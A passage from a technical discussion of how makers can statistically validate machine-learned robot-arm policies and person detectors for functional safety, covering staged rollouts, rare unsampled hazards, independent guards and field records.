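Gao and colleagues distinguish releasing new weights from activating them on a robot, and say that validation has to come before release. Keeping the steps apart lets a maker activate a new version on a few arms first:

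| Stage | Arms | Time | Arm-hours | 95% upper bound on hourly failures, if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10 | 7 days | 1,680 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Wider trial | 100 | 30 days | 72,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 30 days | 720,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Staging limits the damage from a bad version. A version that fails every 1,000 hours would fail once or twice in the pilot but every hour across the whole fleet. But staging can't supply the evidence for PL d if updates are frequent. If a maker with 1,000 arms releases a new version every 30 days, no version gets past the last row, where the bound is still four times the limit of 10⁻⁶. Frequent updates therefore suit a model that works behind a guard much better than one that performs a safety function.

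### Harmful situations that no sample contains

Sceptics doubt that any of this covers the most harmful situations. Besides Omron's objection that a factory's inputs change, they argue that these situations are rare and strange, such as a worker lying under the conveyor to reach a dropped tool, and so are missing from every sample.

The strength of this argument depends on how the testers obtained the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 such situations and each occurs once in 100 million entries. Testers who stage entries from a list will include none that they haven't thought of, however many tests they run. A random sample of 3 million real entries will also miss almost all of the 1,000 situations, but together they make up 1 in 100,000 entries, so the sample will contain about 30 such entries. If the detector fails in all of them, the testers will see about 30 failures, so they can measure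 the rare situations as a group without being able to name them.

The sceptics still have good points. Failures in rare situations may be more harmful than failures in common ones, but a failure probability gives them equal weight. Some rare situations occur in clusters, as when smoke fills a hall, so a sample from ten factories may contain none of them. Others first arise after the testers have taken the sample.

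One approach is to restrict the domain and enforce its limits. A light sensor, a list of permitted parts and a locked gate let the robot make an ordinary stop in many unusual situations. Liu and colleagues narrowed the domain through their choice of inputs. Their policy receives the wrench's position relative to the nut, so the nut's position on the bench doesn't matter. Ahmed and colleagues keep the arm where the policy recognises the goal, assuming that nothing absent from the demonstrations blocks the view. All of these measures cover only what someone decided to measure, so a light sensor won't detect a mirror, for example.

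The stronger reply to the sceptics is to add an independent guard, so that the model's target is to need the guard no more than about once in 100 hours. The maker can check that target on the arm at its own site, and again after every change. The sceptics' argument then applies mainly to hazards the guard can't sense, such as the worker lying below the scanner's beam. Runtime failure detectors aren't independent in this way if they share the policy's camera and part of its network.

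### Records that would settle the dispute

Data from working factories could show who is right. For each arm, the maker would record the hours run, the model version, the conditions from the operational profile, and each time the guard acted. Where a person detector runs alongside a scanner, the scanner reveals many of the detector's misses without anyone getting hurt. Someone would then note whether the conditions of each failure were in the profile, whether the tests had included them, and whether a runtime detector raised an alarm.

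The statistical approach works for that kind of cell if these records show that reweighted test results predict the rates at new sites and that few failures come from unlisted conditions. If most failures come from unlisted conditions, the sceptics are right, and better profiles won't help much. Comparing the rates before and after each update would show how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

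If each arm has one guard demand per 100 hours, 1,000 arms running around the clock produce about 240 a day. A few dozen well-documented cases are enough to tell whether unlisted conditions cause a tenth of the demands or half, so the first answers needn't take long. Counting dangerous failures of the person detector would take far longer, and makers would have to combine records from several companies, covering at least one winter.
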